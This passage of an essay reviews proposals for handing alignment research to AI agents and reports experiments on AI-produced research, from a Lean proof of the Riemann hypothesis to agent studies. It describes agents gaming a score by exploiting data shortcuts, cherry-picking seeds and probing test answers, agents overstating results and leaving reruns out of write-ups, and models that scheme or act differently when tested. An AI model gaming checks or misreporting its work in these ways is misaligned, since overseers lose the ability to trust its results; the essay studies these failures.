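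4. They test the agents on material they kept out of training, for instance everything after 2020. Can the agents forecast events better than people, and can they rediscover the main results in major fields?
5. If so, developers ask the agents a question that matters, such as whether to deploy a new model. The agents do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, and the developers defer to their combined answer.

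Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who influence where the stone goes without placing it on the target. The graders don't need to know the right answer, only to recognise good ways of looking for it. The agents don't have to be perfect reasoners either, as long as they reach better conclusions than people would.

The plan requires that the agents not be "egregiously misaligned". By this Clymer means that they mostly do their work earnestly, as human researchers do, and are not secretly working out how to get the highest score or gain power. They must also stay that way as the research gets harder, perhaps by monitoring one another. He thinks it is plausible that AIs will be egregiously sycophantic by default, because an AI that has learned to make its reasoning look reasonable would also do well in this training. Researchers would therefore have to rule out such sycophancy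 first.

Yudkowsky had pressed Clymer on a similar plan in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He asked readers to imagine that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy wanted an AI to say honestly whether the foundation's belief in "AGI in 2050" was groundless and driven by social conformity, but could train the AI only on the foundation's own writing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He asked how the foundation would get an AI that could tell it that it was wrong. Clymer replied in a later exchange that developers can train an AI to imitate how people improve their opinions over time, and check whether it appears to respond to evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do.

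This answers part of the challenge. A foundation with mistaken views about AI could still recognise careful reasoning about student loans. But its graders would have to recognise careful reasoning about AI too, or hope that the habit of reasoning carefully about other topics carried over to AI.

A critic of Clymer's post also thought he had misunderstood the word "slop". The critic wrote that it means work whose faults are so subtle that people can hardly tell it from good work, not just bad work. The critic found language models hard to use for mathematics and unusual algorithms because finding and fixing such mistakes seemed to take longer than starting from scratch. Clymer replied that his agents would learn to look for subtle problems in their own work, and would find them insofar as humans do. That standard is reasonable if the aim is only to match human researchers, but it is less reassuring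 about the mistakes the critic had in mind, which the graders would also miss.

The tests on held-out discoveries are the most useful part of the proposal, because the graders' opinions can't change what happened after 2020. An agent that rediscovered many results would clearly be a capable researcher. But such tests can only use discoveries that people eventually recognised. Clymer also suggests holding out alignment research from 2020 to 2025, where a match would show only that the agent thinks like the field, which may have been wrong. A commenter added that unless developers severely restrict what an agent knows, it may be able to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, and behave differently in each. The tests therefore can't establish Clymer's condition that the agents are earnest.

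### Starting with experiments

Carlsmith's proposal relies less on a single method of training. He notes that people can evaluate work by examining the work itself, the process that produced it, or both. A reader of a new string theory textbook, for example, could check its equations or ask whether competent professors wrote it. People who say that nobody can evaluate AI alignment research usually mean the finished work. Evidence about how developers trained the AI and how it behaves elsewhere could partly make up for the difficulty of evaluating that work directly.

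Carlsmith also thinks some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. People can check empirical alignment research by experiment, as in ordinary science. Experiments and formal proofs don't help much with conceptual alignment research, so people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He would then use a huge amount of this automated research to improve the tools for judging conceptual research. For instance, the AIs would study how training carries over to new tasks, or test ways to detect scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

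One reader objected that normal science already depends heavily on conceptual thinking. The reader had found two estimates of how quickly cells reabsorb neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. The lower estimate seemed to come from timing how fast the chemical left the gap between two neurons and assuming that reabsorption removed it, but the reader thought most of it was diffusing away. A scientist who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. Noticing the problem requires asking whether the experiment measures what the experimenters think it does. The reader expected some of Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research to have the same fault.

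Carlsmith agrees that science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but he defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research under Carlsmith's definition because physicists could check it with predictions and mathematics. If an AI suggested that the lower estimate measured diffusion, biologists could probably design an experiment to test this.

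The reader then asked how anyone would know what the AI had failed to mention. As with flaws in software, a researcher can usually check a missing idea that the AI names, but not the AI's claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that this happens in every field. A company that wants its AI to suggest better model architectures can't be sure it has heard all the good ones either. He was looking for reasons alignment would be harder than such work.

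His definition still holds despite the objection, but his plan needs more than a definition. Overlooking an architecture makes the company somewhat less efficient, whereas overlooking a flaw in a test for scheming could make a dangerous system look safe.

It also matters how much of alignment is empirical. In the discussion of Clymer's post, one commenter estimated that AIs able to do week-long machine learning tasks, but without interesting ideas, could plausibly speed up safety work five to ten times if they were cheap and fast enough. A critic replied that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the work. Even if AIs did them instantly, the tasks would need to make up 80% of the work for a fivefold speedup and 90% for a tenfold one. The critic thought that solving alignment takes a deep human understanding of intelligence, which is mostly a different kind of work, while the commenter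 thought that ordinary experiments could do a lot to make the AIs that people later rely on safer, and neither had evidence that would settle the disagreement.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that hard-to-evaluate work is a problem for all kinds of automation, including research on making AI more capable, because this gives companies strong reasons to solve it. But he warns that the stakes may be lower in other fields, and that the solutions may come too late.

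Charlie Griffin gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. Some tasks are unsafe to verify because the only direct test is to try the thing and see what happens. Medicine has a similar problem. Giving a drug to a patient is informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect in a person. Capabilities researchers can usually get feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe, since a good idea eventually improves a benchmark score. Alignment researchers can't deploy a misaligned superintelligence and adjust the training after a catastrophe. If this difference lasts, companies could solve the evaluation problems that affect their profits and leave those of alignment largely unsolved.

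### Honest AIs and misleading evidence

All these replies are weaker if the AIs are scheming. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if the AIs are not scheming. They imagine a series of AI agents, each helping people study whether its more capable successor is safe. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent, and it helps assess the one after.

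Producing the estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weak, safe model implies about a much stronger one. Scientists have often made systematic errors of judgement. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They could correct their mistake because they could keep testing. Bowkis and colleagues cite Griffin's point that alignment lacks safe tests of this kind, so an optimistic assessment could lead to disaster before anyone corrects it.

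Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's to be harder to find. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. A reviewer can easily understand this mistake once somebody points it out, but might never think to look for it. Later alignment research might depend on concepts that people cannot understand at all.

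Even if every paper is sound, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence makes scheming very unlikely. But they may all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

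This can make a large difference, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that an agent is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a different test, which an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, passing all ten lowers the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory shared by the papers is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes every test. Passing all ten then lowers the probability only to about 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

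Copies of one model share their training and many of their blind spots, which is a problem for the argument that thousands of AIs are as good as extra time. The people who review their work may share biases too. Developers could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then they would be relying on its judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must find a way to train agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. One approach, which resembles Clymer's, is to train them on related tasks that people can grade and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, developers who want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing, and developers who can't judge the new experiment won't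 find out. Clymer and Carlsmith both recognise this generalisation problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports successes on alignment tasks with measurable results but, citing Bowkis and colleagues, acknowledges that its findings may not extend to open-ended research.

The other approach is scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue about a claim until a person has to decide only one small point. This helps if the small points are easier to judge than the whole, but some will still be hard, such as how relevant an experiment is to the next agent. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated, as they are in the ten papers.

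Bowkis and colleagues make a strong case that such errors could get through, but they do not estimate how often this would happen, or how many of them human researchers would make in the same position. They also only partly support Wentworth. They share his fear of work that looks right and isn't. But while he thinks the most valuable thing people can do is improve human judgement, they expect that choosing and training better human judges will probably not be enough, because human judgement is fundamentally limited.

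Experiments could test part of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can already judge, and measuring how much each method of oversight helps the non-experts. They also suggest asking agents to continue research projects that people have finished but that the agents have never seen, much as Clymer proposed.

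## What AI-produced research has shown so far

By late 2026 AI systems had produced enough research to test some of these claims. How much a client could rely on the results depended heavily on how easy they were to check, and mathematical results were the easiest to check.

### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and 17 million lines is probably more than people have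 ever written in it by hand.

The Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof as correct by the next day, before anyone could have read it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They could do this because a formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains. Each step is so small that a program can check it without any insight into prime numbers. The program rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter whether Claude was honest or whether Alpöge understood every part.

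The program could have a bug, and Lean had one in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. So the communities ran several independent checkers, written in different programming languages. Two come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on university servers and also found no errors.

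People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Writing it in Lean for all "natural numbers" makes it false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that made the statement easier to prove than intended would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

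This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Experts have vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. Other statements take much more work to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

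A client can also misread which theorem the code proves. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would think the conjecture itself had been checked.

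The Riemann proof shows that a client's ignorance need not limit what an expert can deliver. Someone who knows no number theory can now rely on a result that the best mathematicians failed to prove for more than 160 years. But this client relies on specialists who wrote the formal statement and built the checkers. Alignment has no agreed formal statement of what a solution must achieve, as Wentworth pointed out to Christiano, so its researchers can't yet rely on specialists in this way.

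### Results without understanding

The proof was also released before there was an explanation of it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims without proving any of them outright. According to Williams, the proof was too long and rough to tell whether it contained the new ideas mathematicians had hoped for. This lack of understanding is no reason to doubt the theorem, but it would matter more in alignment, where people may need to understand why a method works to know whether it will still work on a smarter system.

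STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules partly because authors can now submit results they don't understand. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it. For the 2027 conference, authors may submit at most five papers each, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each paper needs a 20–30 minute video in which an author explains the main ideas on camera, though authors may use AI to prepare the slides. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

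The organisers call these rules experiments. Besides testing understanding, they want to have speakers who can answer questions and to receive fewer papers to review. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, whereas STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665. The rules are still good evidence that people can now get important results from an AI without the expertise to produce them themselves. These people rely on experts, though, because a committee of 99 theorists and its reviewers judge the papers. A video can show that an author understands an argument, but not that the argument is right.

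### Alignment research with a score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried automation on a problem from alignment itself. At Anthropic, they asked AI agents how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for people who must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Their score, the performance gap recovered, compares three results on a test:

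score = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% using only the weak teacher scores 0.75. (These numbers are invented.)

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since they worked 800 hours in total and could invent new methods. The agents did better when each started from a different research direction. Without this guidance they soon converged on a few approaches, so even a vague suggestion from the client was useful.

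The methods transferred only partly. The best one also worked on a mathematics task and a coding task, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents were working with.

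The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- They found shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next.
- They changed one test answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.
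- In the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong student.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found others. Some tricks even passed a standard safeguard, a second test on data unlike the training data. Limiting how often the agents could submit answers helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

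This experiment supports both sides of the dispute. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, as people who think checking is easier would expect. A better expert also helped enormously when there was a good way to score the work. But a client who looked only at the score would have rewarded cheating, and Wen and colleagues knew the problem well enough to notice it. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which again depends on the client's understanding. They also expect that agents trained only on outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

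In a follow-up study, researchers at Anthropic had agents reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, as measured by benchmarks. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The model this method produced also behaved more safely in a separate audit of longer conversations. This is better evidence of transfer than the first study provided, but the benchmarks and the audit both measure failures that people already know how to look for. In its summary, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

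### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They asked the papers' own authors to review the results, because a score can't settle most research questions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

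The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. The human authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas, but they rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

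Two papers are a small sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults were serious, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had much the same result.

In this study the bottleneck was the expert, meaning the AI agents doing the research. The study's human authors, who were about as well informed as a client can be, found serious faults in the agents' papers. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted along the way raised many of the same objections, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. A more expert client could have rejected the papers more confidently but would still have had no good ones to accept. Wentworth's claim that a better AI would help only slightly does not fit this case.

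*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test by the research group Epoch AI, in which the agents also misrepresented their work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for training time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

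Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good one. This can make a useless method look effective. If a method's results follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two standard deviations above the method's true mean. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Both also exaggerated how new and important their methods were.

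Informed judges caught the faults in both studies, but neither study had a comparison group of less informed judges, so the studies don't show how often such judges would be fooled. Less informed judges would probably have found the second study's faults harder to catch. The weak data in the first study was visible in the papers, and an AI reviewer could point it out, but even an expert who read only Sol's write-up could not have seen that reruns were missing from it. Owen and Bye found the missing reruns because they could examine the training runs and the models' reasoning. A client may therefore need access to the expert's working records as well as an understanding of the subject.

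Ordinary reviewers are not very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A laboratory that submitted many AI-written papers could expect some weak ones to be accepted.

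Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### When the expert gets better

More capable models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers without seeing the correct answers. When stronger models wrote the answers, the judges caught a substantially smaller share of the wrong ones and were only slightly better at recognising the right ones. Harder questions probably don't explain this, since the study found no predictable relationship between a question's difficulty and the judges' ability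 to spot wrong answers.

A client can still benefit from a stronger expert. In another invented example, a weak AI writes 100 papers, 10 of them good, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The client gets 9 good papers and 9 bad ones. A stronger AI writes 40 good papers out of 100, but its mistakes are subtler, so the reviewer now accepts 30% of the bad ones. The client gets 36 good papers and 18 bad ones. A larger share of the accepted papers are good, but twice as many bad ones get through, which is worse for a client who can't survive a single missed error.

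When a strong model gave the answers, GPT-4o was little better than a much smaller model at judging the easiest and the hardest questions. All the judges were AI systems, though, and all the questions had known answers, so the study doesn't measure how well people would do with AI help on open research questions.

The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments are somewhat encouraging on this point, because they identified the most damaging flaws, and a client can often confirm a flaw once somebody names it. But they listed those flaws alongside many trivial ones, and a non-expert might not know which to take seriously. They also never recommended accepting a paper in the agents' internal reviews. Both papers were bad, so there is no way to tell whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

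Reviewers also depend on what the expert tells them. If an AI could not find a file it needed, worked around the gap and left this out of its report, a reviewer who saw only the report would have no reason to ask about the file.
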